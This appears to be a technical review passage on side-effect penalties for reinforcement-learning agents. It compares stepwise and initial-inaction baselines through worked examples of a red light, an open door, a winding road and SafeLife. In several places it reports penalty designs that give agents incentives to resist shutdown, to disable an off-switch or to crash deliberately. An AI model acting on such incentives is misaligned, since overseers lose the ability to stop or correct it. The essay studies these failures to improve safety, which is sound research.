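At 99.9% accuracy the share rises to 0.91. A lower $\gamma$ makes the average more reliable but gives distant harm less weight. No value of $H$ or $\gamma$ is right for every environment, so the designer needs some idea of how long harm takes to appear and how far ahead the model can be trusted.

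### Learning what inaction does

An agent without a perfect model can use records of what happened when it waited. Krakovna and colleagues did this in their 2020 experiments, sampling no-op outcomes from the agent's own experience. They assumed that the state would stay the same where the agent had not yet tried the no-op. On their gridworlds, the results were similar to those from an exact model.

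They used these outcomes for the initial inaction baseline, not for rollouts, and their agents trained for at least 50,000 episodes on small boards. An agent in a larger environment will visit many states without ever waiting there. Its model then assumes that waiting changes nothing, which is wrong in exactly the cases that rollouts are meant to detect. For example, if the agent has never waited while a vase was on the belt, its model predicts that the vase will stay there unharmed, and the rollout shows no breakage.

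A rollout is also more likely than a one-step baseline to run into such a gap. If the agent has tried the no-op in 90% of states and the gaps fall at random, the chance that every prediction is based on experience is 90% for one step but only 39% for nine. Once a rollout reaches a gap, it stays there, because the model predicts the same state at every later step.

### Large environments without rollouts

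Model-free AUP avoids these problems by not using rollouts, but the lack of rollouts is also why it disabled the off-switch in the Correction gridworld. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) also omits rollouts when it applies AUP to a much larger setting, and again uses the one-step comparison of $Q$ values as the penalty.

The setting was SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns and should leave the green ones alone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change over time. SafeLife has billions of states, so a table of all pairs of states is infeasible, and some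 levels contain devices that create new cells at random.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary reward instead of 30. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning values for this reward and 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. Training took 8 GPU-hours per trial, compared with 6 for the same algorithm without a penalty. On the levels with random cell creation, the AUP agent earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On another task, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter.

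The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed naturally, so it includes delayed damage. Turner and colleagues list chaos that "unfolds over time" as a difference between SafeLife and the earlier gridworlds. A penalty without rollouts can still reduce delayed damage where the agent can't repair the pattern it disrupts, as with the vase that nobody can catch.

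The discount limits how much distant rewards affect the $Q$ values. With the $\gamma = 0.97$ used in the experiments, a reward 100 steps away has about 5% of the weight of an immediate one, but episodes on some levels lasted hundreds of steps.

Their appendix also contains a bound that shows what the penalty leaves out. Take auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, and two states from which the agent can always reach the other in at most $k$ steps. No auxiliary value can then differ between them by more than

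$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

They use this to show that AUP penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly, but the same limit applies even if the agent never reverses the action. Putting a vase on the belt takes one step to undo, so the difference is at most 1, compared with 250 for losing a vase outright at the earlier default of $\gamma = 0.996$.

The SafeLife results therefore show that a one-step penalty can be useful where effects spread over time, but not that it handles delay in general. The experiments did not test a version with rollouts, and the score doesn't separate immediate damage from delayed damage. In three of the four tasks, the patterns changed only if the agent disturbed them. Rollouts would have been hard to add, since the program would have needed a model of the game's random events or many sampled futures. Turner and colleagues mention, as a possible improvement,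 directly learning the difference between acting and waiting instead of learning two $Q$ values and subtracting them.

### Implementations from 2025 and 2026

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the stepwise baseline in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. Their gridworld is based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child. The agent has to reach a goal, avoid breaking vats unnecessarily and free anyone trapped inside one. It learns values for 30 random reward functions, which they call imaginary spaces. Its side-effect penalty is the average loss in $Q_i(s,a)$ compared with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, ignoring gains. A separate term rewards the agent for improving a trapped person's prospects, because someone already in a vat stays there if the agent does nothing.

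The baseline is computed from learned values alone, without a model or rollouts. In the simplest level without a trapped person, the side-effect penalty alone raised the share of vats left intact from about 4% to over 99%. But the experiment doesn't test delayed effects, because a vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it and the other person never moves.

Tong and colleagues' method of learning values could make delayed side effects harder to handle in a random environment. Their update replaces a stored value only when the new estimate is higher. This suits a deterministic world, where a better result shows that a better option exists. But if an agent had a one in ten chance of catching a falling vase, a single catch would permanently raise the value of trying. The agent would then treat the vase as safe and receive little or no penalty for dropping it.

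*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also builds on the one-step form of AUP, with a designated baseline action $a_0$ in place of the no-op. The AUP penalty it describes therefore has the same weakness on delayed effects as model-free AUP.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets the designer choose the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy, so the reference doesn't have to be inaction. For example, a doctor treating an early-stage disease could compare surgery with a less invasive treatment. The method adds up discounted utilities over time, but each harm rate compares the two actions from a state that earlier decisions have already changed. So if an operation causes a complication that appears months later, the later harm rates don't attribute it to the operation.

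## Harm the agent has set in motion and could still prevent

With inaction rollouts, the agent receives the whole penalty for a predicted harm on the step when it sets the harm in motion. If it could still prevent the harm afterwards, the penalty gives it no reason to, because doing so wouldn't reduce the penalty it has already received. Victoria Krakovna raised this objection in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which she posted on LessWrong in July 2020 under the username Vika. She and her colleagues had adopted the stepwise baseline a year earlier.

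### The red light

In one of her two examples, an agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B and is rewarded for reaching B. Once the agent has accelerated to set off, the car keeps its speed by default, so the no-op means driving on. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To avoid this, the agent has to stop and accelerate again later.

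Suppose the collision carries a 10-point penalty, reaching B is worth 50 points, and stopping subtracts half a point for lost time. We ignore the car's position and speed.

At A, the agent compares accelerating with staying put. The car hits the pedestrian in the first rollout and never moves in the second, so accelerating brings a penalty of 10. At the light, driving on is the no-op and brings no penalty. If the agent stops, the pedestrian is unharmed in its rollout but injured in the baseline rollout. The truncated difference ignores this gain and gives a penalty of 0, while the absolute difference penalizes it in full and gives 10.

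The initial inaction baseline instead compares every state with one in which the car never left A. It penalizes the agent only if the collision happens, and then in every state that follows, which here means the one at the light and the one at B.

| Choice at the light | Baseline | Penalty on leaving A | Penalty at the light | Penalty at B | Reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | Stepwise | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
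| Stop (losses only) | Stepwise | 10 | 0 | 0 | 39.5 |
| Stop (gains and losses) | Stepwise | 10 | 10 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Drive on | Initial inaction | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Stop | Initial inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.5 |

Under the stepwise baseline, no penalty weight makes the agent set off and then stop for the pedestrian. If the collision counts for $p$ points, driving on is worth $50 - p$ and stopping is worth $49.5 - p$ or $49.5 - 2p$, so driving on always scores higher. For $p$ below 50 the agent sets off, runs the light and hits the pedestrian, and for $p$ above 50 it never leaves A, although it could have made the trip safely. Under the initial inaction baseline it stops whenever $2p$ exceeds half a point. The vase on the conveyor belt was the reverse case, where no weight made the initial inaction baseline work.

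In the comments on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows a need for more information about what matters, since a pedestrian dying is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the incentive to undo the effect is missing in both cases. The deviation measure is meant to capture how bad each effect is, and hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. The arithmetic supports her, since the agent still does better by driving on than by stopping when $p = 0.1$ instead of 10.

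### The open door

In the other example in Krakovna's post, an agent at home has to go to the store. It has to open the front door to get out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Krakovna and colleagues set this example out as a decision process in their 2020 paper on future tasks.

| State | Situation | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| $x_H$ | Agent in the house, vase intact | Open the door: $x_{OV}$ |
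| $x_{OV}$ | Agent outside, door open, vase intact | No-op: $x_{OB}$. Close the door: $x_{CV}$ |
| $x_{OB}$ | Agent outside, door open, vase broken | Walk to the store: $x_{SB}$ |
| $x_{CV}$ | Agent outside, door closed, vase intact | Walk to the store: $x_{SV}$ |
| $x_{SB}$ | Agent at the store, vase broken | Task ends |
| $x_{SV}$ | Agent at the store, vase intact | Task ends |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty in $x_H$ for opening the door, because the rollout from $x_{OV}$ leads to the broken vase in $x_{OB}$. It receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door later. In $x_{OV}$, doing nothing leads to the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. The initial inaction baseline compares every state with $x_H$, where the vase is intact, and the paper concludes that this gives the agent an incentive to close the door.

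That conclusion depends on a detail the example leaves out. Under undiscounted relative reachability, with only the moves in the table, the agent can reach all six states from $x_H$, only $x_{OB}$ and $x_{SB}$ from $x_{OB}$, and only $x_{CV}$ and $x_{SV}$ from $x_{CV}$. Both choices lose four of the six states, so the initial inaction baseline gives a penalty of 4/6 whether the vase breaks or the door is closed.

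The difference between them is that the agent can open a closed door again but can't mend the vase. Adding a move from $x_{CV}$ back to $x_{OV}$ brings five states within reach of $x_{CV}$, and the published conclusion then holds. The penalties for the choice at the open door become:

| Baseline | Counts | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | Losses only | 4/6 | 1/6 |
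| Stepwise with rollouts | Losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Gains and losses | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows also reconcile two of Krakovna's statements. The paper says that the stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to close the door. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, she went further, saying the baseline would penalize the agent for closing it. Either can be true, depending on whether the deviation measure counts gains.

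### Why one baseline cannot do both jobs

Krakovna starts from the claim that stopping at the light is a form of offsetting, because the agent gave the car its speed and now takes that speed away. The penalty depends only on states, and in those terms braking undoes the agent's earlier action just as putting a rescued vase back on the belt does, even though a driver would call braking an ordinary part of the trip.

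She then points out that the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting. This follows because doing nothing is never penalized. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier or why, so it applies to the brake and the door as well as the vase. Only the task reward could still give the agent a reason to offset, for example by subtracting points for injured pedestrians.

The door and red light examples show that people sometimes want offsetting. Many tasks involve a temporary change that someone should reverse afterwards. Filan had earlier proposed a similar test case, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes its surroundings and should clean up the pollution. Krakovna said on AXRP that this case is equivalent to the door example.

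In her view, the two kinds of offsetting differ in whether the effect belongs to the task. Taking the vase off the belt is the purpose of the rescue, so the agent should leave it off. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, and an open door is not part of what someone who wants groceries is after. Lindner and colleagues explain that the reward usually doesn't contain this distinction because designers reward the state that signals completion, not its consequences, even though those consequences are often the reason for doing the task.

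This last premise is the weakest, because the boundary of a task can be unclear. Filan gave the example of an AI system that develops a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they could not have done otherwise, which is all part of the cure's purpose. A designer can't list these effects in advance. Krakovna agreed that they are hard to separate from side effects and thought a solution might need information about human preferences.

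If the premises hold, extending the rollouts won't help. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, which doesn't record which changes the agent made for the sake of the task and which it made along the way. The familiar baselines each fail one of three tests, even with a deviation measure that registers the vase and the sushi:

| Baseline | Closes the door | Leaves a rescued vase alone | Leaves the sushi to the human |
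|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial inaction | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | Yes | Yes |

### Paying for every step on which the task stays done

Krakovna's post recommends the initial inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. The designer rewards every state in which the task is complete, instead of only the step that completes it. Krakovna argues that a reward function should describe the finished task but can't be expected to list what the agent should not do.

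The earlier belt example shows this, with the rescue on step 2 of 20, the possible return to the belt on step 6 and the breakage on step 9. Instead of the single reward of 50 points, the agent now receives $w$ points for every step on which the vase is off the belt, and it loses $\beta$ points for every step on which the vase differs from the baseline. Leaving the vase safe is then worth $19(w - \beta)$, putting it back is worth $4w - 7\beta$, and never touching it is worth 0. The agent therefore rescues the vase and leaves it safe if $w > \beta$, and never touches it if $w < \beta$. No value of $w$ makes it rescue the vase and then put it back.

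Such a reward would also have prevented a problem that Krakovna recalled on AXRP. In her first version of the belt environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase back on the belt and took it off again, collecting the reward each time. She fixed this by arranging the board so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called a hack.

Lindner and colleagues object to the proposal on three grounds:

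- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent accept other side effects. At $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, an agent that could reach the vase only by smashing a window would do so as long as the window counted for less than the vase.
- Many tasks have no completed state. Some agents earn reward bit by bit for as long as they run.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. At the same values, the agent gains one point for each step on which the vase stays safe, so a shutdown after step 10 would cost it 10 points. With a single reward on step 2, it would have nothing left to lose.

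The initial inaction baseline also becomes less meaningful the longer an agent runs. After a year of work, the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing for that year. Krakovna doubted in 2021 that such a world was still relevant.

### Resetting the baseline at each reward

Where the designer can't reward completed states, Krakovna suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Let $\tau$ be the time at which the agent last received a reward, or 0 if it has received none. The baseline state is then

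$$s'_t = I^{\,t-\tau}(s_\tau).$$

She clarified in the comments that inaction begins at the rewarded state and the no-ops continue from there. Comparing all later states with $s_\tau$ itself would make it a starting-state baseline, which would bring interference back.

This version handles all three examples. The agent receives its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, so the new baseline begins with a safe vase and the agent has nothing to offset. The driver receives no reward before B, so the baseline remains a parked car and it has a reason to stop at the light. The same is true of the open door until the agent reaches the store.

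With $\tau = 0$, the formula gives the initial inaction baseline, and with $\tau = t-1$ it gives the stepwise one. If the agent receives a reward on every step, the method becomes the stepwise baseline and has the same fault. Designers often add small rewards for progress, called shaping rewards, to help an agent learn. A point for every metre driven would reset the baseline as soon as the car moved, and the agent would run the light again. Krakovna therefore assumes that rewards are rare and include no shaping.

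Resetting the baseline is also a problem when harm is still pending. Suppose the door is still open when the agent receives its reward for leaving the house. The new baseline starts with an open door, so the vase breaks by default. Krakovna adds inaction rollouts at each reset and at the end of the episode to penalize such harm. This gives the agent a reason to close the door before it collects the reward, but not afterwards. On AXRP she called the resetting approach "a bit hacky".

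### Versions that need no record of time

The initial inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed, so the penalty lacks the Markov property. Krakovna's post offers two ways to restore it.

One option is to draw a state at random from the inaction rollout that starts at $s_0$ and use it as the baseline. This requires only a model of the no-op, but it can bring back interference. Suppose the human would eat the sushi on step 5 of a 20-step episode, and the program draws one of the 20 states after $s_0$ with equal probability. In 4 of the 20 cases, the baseline state still contains the sushi, so an idle agent is penalized once the human has eaten it. In the other 16, saving the sushi brings no penalty under undiscounted relative reachability. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere, about a fifth as strong as with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna's claim that a Markov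 version can meet all her criteria, given a good task reward, seems too optimistic for this version.

The alternative is to calculate one penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction. The program could choose a random number of steps, follow each policy for that long and compare the two final states. The agent is then penalized for a collision only if its policy is to drive through the light. When a commenter asked how this would simplify learning, Krakovna acknowledged that it requires a complete model of the environment. The agent also has to stick to its policy, because if it could revise its plan at the light, a penalty calculated at A would no longer influence the choice.

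### The future-task method

Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room can't put flowers in it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalize side effects by adding an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks.

Each future task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps that the best policy for task $i$ needs from $s$. Without a baseline, the auxiliary reward is

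$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_t) = \beta\, D(s_t)\, \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s_t)}\right].$$

The factor $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s_t$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. Here $1-\gamma$ represents the probability that the current task stops at that step and the next one begins.

On its own, this reward encourages interference, because an agent that keeps the human from eating the sushi can complete more future tasks. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode and is therefore in the initial inaction baseline state $s'_t$. Both agents attempt the future task, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the real agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs $n'$, both have arrived after $\max(n,n')$ steps, so the task is now worth the expected value of $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$.

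If the human has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, the reference agent can never complete a task involving sushi. The real agent then gets no reward for such tasks, whether or not it saved the sushi.

In a deterministic environment, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. For each task, relative reachability gives a penalty of $\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. The agent can't affect $n'$, so lowering this penalty is the same as raising the auxiliary reward. The equivalence also leads to a proof that the method avoids interference, because no policy can earn more than $\gamma^{n'}$ for a task, and an agent that does nothing earns exactly that.

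The proof fails in a random environment. Suppose a person breaks a vase 10% of the time, and a future task needs the vase intact. If chance events in the agent's world and the reference agent's world are independent, and the agent does nothing, the vase is intact in both worlds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Stopping the person raises this to 0.9, so the agent gains by interfering. Krakovna and colleagues suggest conditioning on the random seed, which has the practical difficulties discussed in the previous section.

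They tested the method with Q-learning agents on five gridworlds, including Sushi and Box from the earlier experiments. In this version of Vase, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. The two Soko-coin puzzles have two or three coins and the same number of boxes, which the agent may push into positions from which it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode.

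| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
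| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline prevents nearly all the interference and makes no difference to the other side effects. Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ more realistically than in the 2019 experiments. For the exact agents, they took the highest value that still allowed full reward on the current task, which a designer could do without access to a hidden performance score.

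None of the five gridworlds contains a case like the door. The vase breaks on contact, a box is stuck as soon as the agent pushes it into a corner, and the human causes the delayed event in Sushi. The comparison also doesn't include an agent with a stepwise baseline. The paper's recommendation to prefer the initial inaction baseline therefore rests on the door example and the reasoning behind it.

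A small change to the example exposes a gap in the method itself. Suppose the wind arrives ten steps after the agent reaches the store, and the house is three steps away. The vase is still intact when the task ends. The method assumes that the agent will follow the best policy for each future task. If a future task involves the vase, the agent would go home and close the door before the wind arrives. Almost every task is therefore still achievable, and leaving the door open barely lowers the agent's reward. The one-step comparison made the same assumption about a vase on a conveyor belt. Adding an inaction rollout at the end of the task, as Krakovna's post proposes for the resetting baseline, would include the breakage.

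### Later replies

Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. They proposed using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Under their proposal, the agent may not undo the effects of completing its task, defined as the variables that the goal state directly influences, but it may undo anything else. The agent therefore has to leave the vase intact, since that follows from the rescue, but may close the door, since the door being open comes before arrival at the store.

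The proposal needs a causal graph of the environment and a distinct goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that have no such state. The proposal also fails on Filan's power plant example. The pollution follows from the finished plant, so the rule would protect it as an effect of the task, although people want the agent to clean it up. This makes the power plant a harder case than the door, where the unwanted effect comes from a step on the way to the goal.

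In the comments on Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi suggested a simpler baseline: compare each possible next state with the current one. At the light the pedestrian is still unharmed, so driving on would bring a large penalty and stopping a small one. Alexander Turner replied that he liked this baseline but that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now, so letting someone switch it off would count as a great loss. The baseline would also penalize an idle agent when the human eats the sushi.

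By May 2021, Krakovna regarded the choice of baseline as "very much an open question" and thought there might be no elegant answer. No experiment on the door or the red light appears to have been published yet, although a gridworld with the six states of the door example would be enough to compare the baselines. Tong and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline in 2025 because it doesn't penalize an action repeatedly and makes inaction free, but these properties also cause the failure at the light. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed penalty weight with one the system adjusts as it runs, and proves limits on how often violations occur. Adjusting the weight would not by itself make the driver stop, because no value of $p$ makes the driver stop.

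*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about pricing the actions of software agents. It counts an action as having a side effect if the action changes certain external records or systems compared with a null action, unless the agent alone can reverse the change freely and at once. For example, an agent might open a security permission to do a job, then leave it open even though it could close it at any time. Under this definition alone, neither step has a side effect, because opening the permission is reversible and leaving it open is the null action.

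Changing the reference action can solve the problem at the light. If the reference action in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* comes from a baseline policy that stops at red lights, the agent receives a penalty as soon as it drives on. The designer then has to supply a policy that already stops when it should.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task method use an auxiliary reward to protect the agent's own options. A pedestrian's injury therefore matters only as far as it limits what the agent can do. The paper instead uses a veto based on a set of safe states, worked out backwards from the harm. In the red-light example, this set would contain every state from which the agent can still avoid the collision. Accelerating at A keeps the agent in the set because it can still brake, but driving on at the light takes it out. The veto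 would allow the trip and forbid the collision, but only if someone had specified beforehand that hitting a pedestrian counts as harm.

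## Judging one step of a plan as if the agent then stopped

An inaction rollout predicts what would happen if the agent took one action and then never acted again. This makes many ordinary actions look harmful, because they are safe only if the agent follows them with another action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but leaves out the further actions the agent needs to land safely.

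Suppose a robot jumps across a ditch while carrying a vase. It takes off at time 0 and must stretch out its legs at time 1, or it falls over and breaks the vase. In the inaction rollout after the jump, the robot doesn't stretch out its legs, so it is in the air at position 0 and the vase is broken from position 1 onwards. In the baseline rollout, the robot stands at the edge of the ditch and the vase stays intact. If smashing the vase outright would bring a penalty of $\beta$, then jumping brings a penalty of $0.99\beta$ under the average over all future steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot receives this penalty even if it always lands perfectly.

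At time 1, the agent would fall if it did nothing, so stretching out its legs saves the vase. The truncated difference adds no penalty for this gain, while the absolute difference adds another $\beta$. The total penalty for a jump that damages nothing is therefore $0.99\beta$ with the truncated difference and $1.99\beta$ with the absolute difference.

Without rollouts, the jump itself would bring no penalty, because the deviation measure would assume the best possible use of every later step, including a perfect landing. An inaction rollout assumes instead that the robot does nothing to land, so neither method accounts for how well the robot actually lands.

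### Two bends in a road

Unlike a jump, which is over quickly, driving requires action for as long as the car is moving. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. They give no numbers, but the example can be worked out from their formulas.

A car is parked ten steps before a bend in the road, and a second bend comes ten steps after the first. After that the road is straight and empty. Once the car is moving, it goes straight ahead unless the agent turns the wheel. The only source of value is a drivable car, worth 1 until it crashes and 0 afterwards. As before, $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalties below are in units of $\beta$.

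| Action | What follows if the agent then stops acting | What follows the no-op | Losses only | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set off | Crash ten steps later | Car stays parked | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Turn at the first bend | Crash ten steps later | Crash now | 0 | 0.10 |
| Turn at the second bend | No crash | Crash now | 0 | 1 |
| Whole trip | | | 0.90 | 2 |

Setting off looks like a loss because its rollout ends in a crash at the first bend. Turning there only postpones the crash in the rollout, which is a gain of $1 - \gamma^{10}$, or about 0.10. Turning at the second bend prevents the crash, so the gain is 1. The absolute difference penalizes both turns, even though the car would crash without them. Each extra bend, at the same spacing, would add another 0.10.

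The truncated difference gives no penalty for either turn in this example, but it could register a small loss in a more detailed one. If the car can't turn round, the agent can no longer wreck it at the first bend once the car has passed that bend. Relative reachability would count a wreck there as one lost state.

Comparing at a single position, as Turner and colleagues do, distributes the penalty differently. With the absolute difference, the total is 2 whether or not $H$ is below 10, but the penalized steps change. If $H$ is below 10, setting off has no penalty and each turn has a penalty of 1. If $H$ is 10 or more, setting off has a penalty of 1 and the first turn has none, because both futures then contain a wreck.

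A large enough penalty can make the agent crash on purpose. Suppose the agent takes over a car that a human has already set in motion, and reaching the destination is worth 50 points. With averaging and the absolute difference, the two turns incur a total penalty of $1.10\beta$. If the penalty weight $\beta$ is above about 46, the agent does best by letting the car crash at the first bend, because doing nothing incurs no penalty. With the same weight, an agent that started in a parked car would stay parked.

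Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the auxiliary value of doing nothing, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a one-step comparison uses their default $\gamma = 0.996$ and a single auxiliary reward of 1 point for every step on which the car is drivable. At a bend, turning is worth 250 auxiliary points and doing nothing is worth 1. The scaled penalty is $249\lambda$, or about 167 points at their default $\lambda = 0.67$, while the task in most of their gridworlds is worth 1 point. They also let the designer divide by the penalty of some mild action instead, which would avoid dividing by such a small number but would still penalize turning.

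The absolute difference penalizes gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch and a driver who turns at a bend both gain, because each avoids a future in which they could achieve almost nothing. Both are therefore penalized, and the size of the gain doesn't show whether people wanted the future that was avoided. Counting only losses would stop penalizing the driver's turns, but it would also stop penalizing the agent for disabling its switch.

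A comment under the post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* calls this the "winding road" problem. The commenter notes that the initial inaction baseline doesn't penalize the turns, and describes the repeated penalties for them as a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing. The initial inaction baseline avoids the problem when the car starts out parked, because the car then stays intact in the baseline. But Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails when the agent takes over a moving car from a human, because the baseline then contains a crash from the start.

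### Coffee spilled in a wreck

Krakovna and colleagues introduced the winding road example to show a harm that the penalty misses. The baseline contains a crash that is at least as bad as spilling coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill.

Adding a clean car as another source of value, with each source weighted one half, shows how this depends on timing. A clean car is worth 1 until the agent stains or wrecks it. If the agent spills coffee while turning at a bend, the clean car is already lost in the baseline, so the truncated difference gives no penalty. If it spills the coffee halfway between the bends, the clean car would have lasted another five steps in the baseline, so the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\gamma^5)$, or about 0.02. On a straight road with no crash ahead, the penalty would be 0.5.

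The absolute difference gives the agent a reason to spill the coffee. A careful turn at the second bend keeps the car drivable and clean, and the penalty for these two gains is 1. A turn that spills the coffee keeps the car drivable but not clean, so the penalty falls to 0.5. If the agent spills its coffee at the first bend, it gets the lower penalty at both bends.

A wreck in the baseline can therefore hide any smaller damage that the wreck would also have caused. Tuning the penalty weight doesn't help. With the truncated difference, a spill at a bend gets no penalty at any weight, and with the absolute difference, a larger weight makes spilling more attractive.

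### Letting the agent finish its plan

For the jump, Lindner and colleagues propose replacing the no-ops after the agent's action with a different policy, such as the agent's current one. They consider inaction the logical choice for the baseline rollout. If the robot follows its current policy after jumping and lands well, the jump brings no penalty.

On the winding road, their proposal removes the penalty for setting off, because in the rollout the agent now steers through both bends. But the baseline at each bend is still an immediate crash, and turning at the first bend now preserves the car for good instead of for ten steps. With the absolute difference, this raises the penalty for the turn from 0.10 to 1. On a road with 20 such bends, the total penalty would be 20, compared with about 3.7 for inaction rollouts.

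The proposal also counts the same effect repeatedly. Suppose the agent's policy is to walk four steps and smash a vase on the fifth. An inaction rollout penalizes only the fifth action. If the rollout follows the agent's policy instead, the first four steps are penalized too, because each leads to a broken vase while the vase in the baseline stays intact. The penalties add up to about 4.9 instead of 1. Waiting would add to the total, because the policy would still smash the vase afterwards, so even a single no-op is penalized. This gives the agent a reason to hurry, since a task that needs an irreversible change incurs a larger total penalty the longer the agent takes to make that change.

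A designer could avoid the repeated counting by using the agent's policy in both rollouts, so that the baseline becomes one no-op followed by the agent's usual behaviour. But the penalty for the agent's own damage is then too small. If the policy is to smash the vase now, the baseline agent smashes it one step later, so the rollouts differ only in that the baseline vase stays intact for one more step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is $0.01\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

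Either version makes learning circular, because the penalty depends on the policy and the policy depends on the penalty. Turner and colleagues' convergence proof avoids this because the auxiliary values converge whatever the main policy is. The penalty therefore converges, and then the agent's values for the penalized reward do too. The proof no longer applies if the penalty also depends on what the agent currently plans to do.

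If both rollouts follow the agent's policy, learning can settle on different policies for the same problem. Suppose $\beta = 10$, only losses count, and walking round the vase reduces the reward by 1. If the current policy is to smash the vase, smashing it brings a penalty of only 0.1, so the agent keeps smashing. If the current policy is to walk round, the vase stays intact in the baseline and smashing it brings a penalty of 10, so the agent keeps walking round. Both policies are stable, and which one the agent learns could depend on where training starts.

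In Lindner and colleagues' version, circularity can discourage an agent from learning a useful skill. A robot that hasn't yet learned to land will fall over in its own rollouts, so it receives a penalty for jumping and has a reason to stop jumping before it has practised enough to land.

### A default that follows the road

Changing only what happens after the agent's action leaves a baseline that still begins with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better form of inaction, such as following the road. If this policy replaces the no-op throughout, the car in the baseline steers round both bends. A careful turn brings no penalty with either difference function, and a turn that spills the coffee brings a penalty of 0.5. If the agent lets go of the wheel, it is now penalized for the crash.

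A fixed default also removes the circularity, because it doesn't change as the agent learns. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. For example, a default of following the road wouldn't work for a robot in mid-air, which would need one that includes landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy they know to be safe, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties there.

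The agent also avoids a penalty for any mistake that the default policy would make. If the default policy followed the road but ignored traffic lights, the agent could run the red light without a penalty at the light. The designer therefore has to anticipate more of what could go wrong.

### Choosing a whole plan at once

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of research on limiting an AI system's impact, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss having the agent commit to a policy for the next $m$ steps instead of choosing one action. The baseline is then $m$ no-ops from the current state. They note that this is the initial inaction baseline restarted at the beginning of each $m$-step window.

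The agent is not penalized for the jump if the window includes both take-off and landing, or for a trip from a parked car if the car is safe when the window ends. But if a window ends while the robot is in the air or the car is approaching a bend, the robot falls or the car crashes in the next window's baseline. A longer window makes this less frequent but does not prevent it. If the car is already moving, the absolute difference still penalizes the agent for avoiding a crash, although a comparison at the end of each window would penalize it once per window instead of at every bend.

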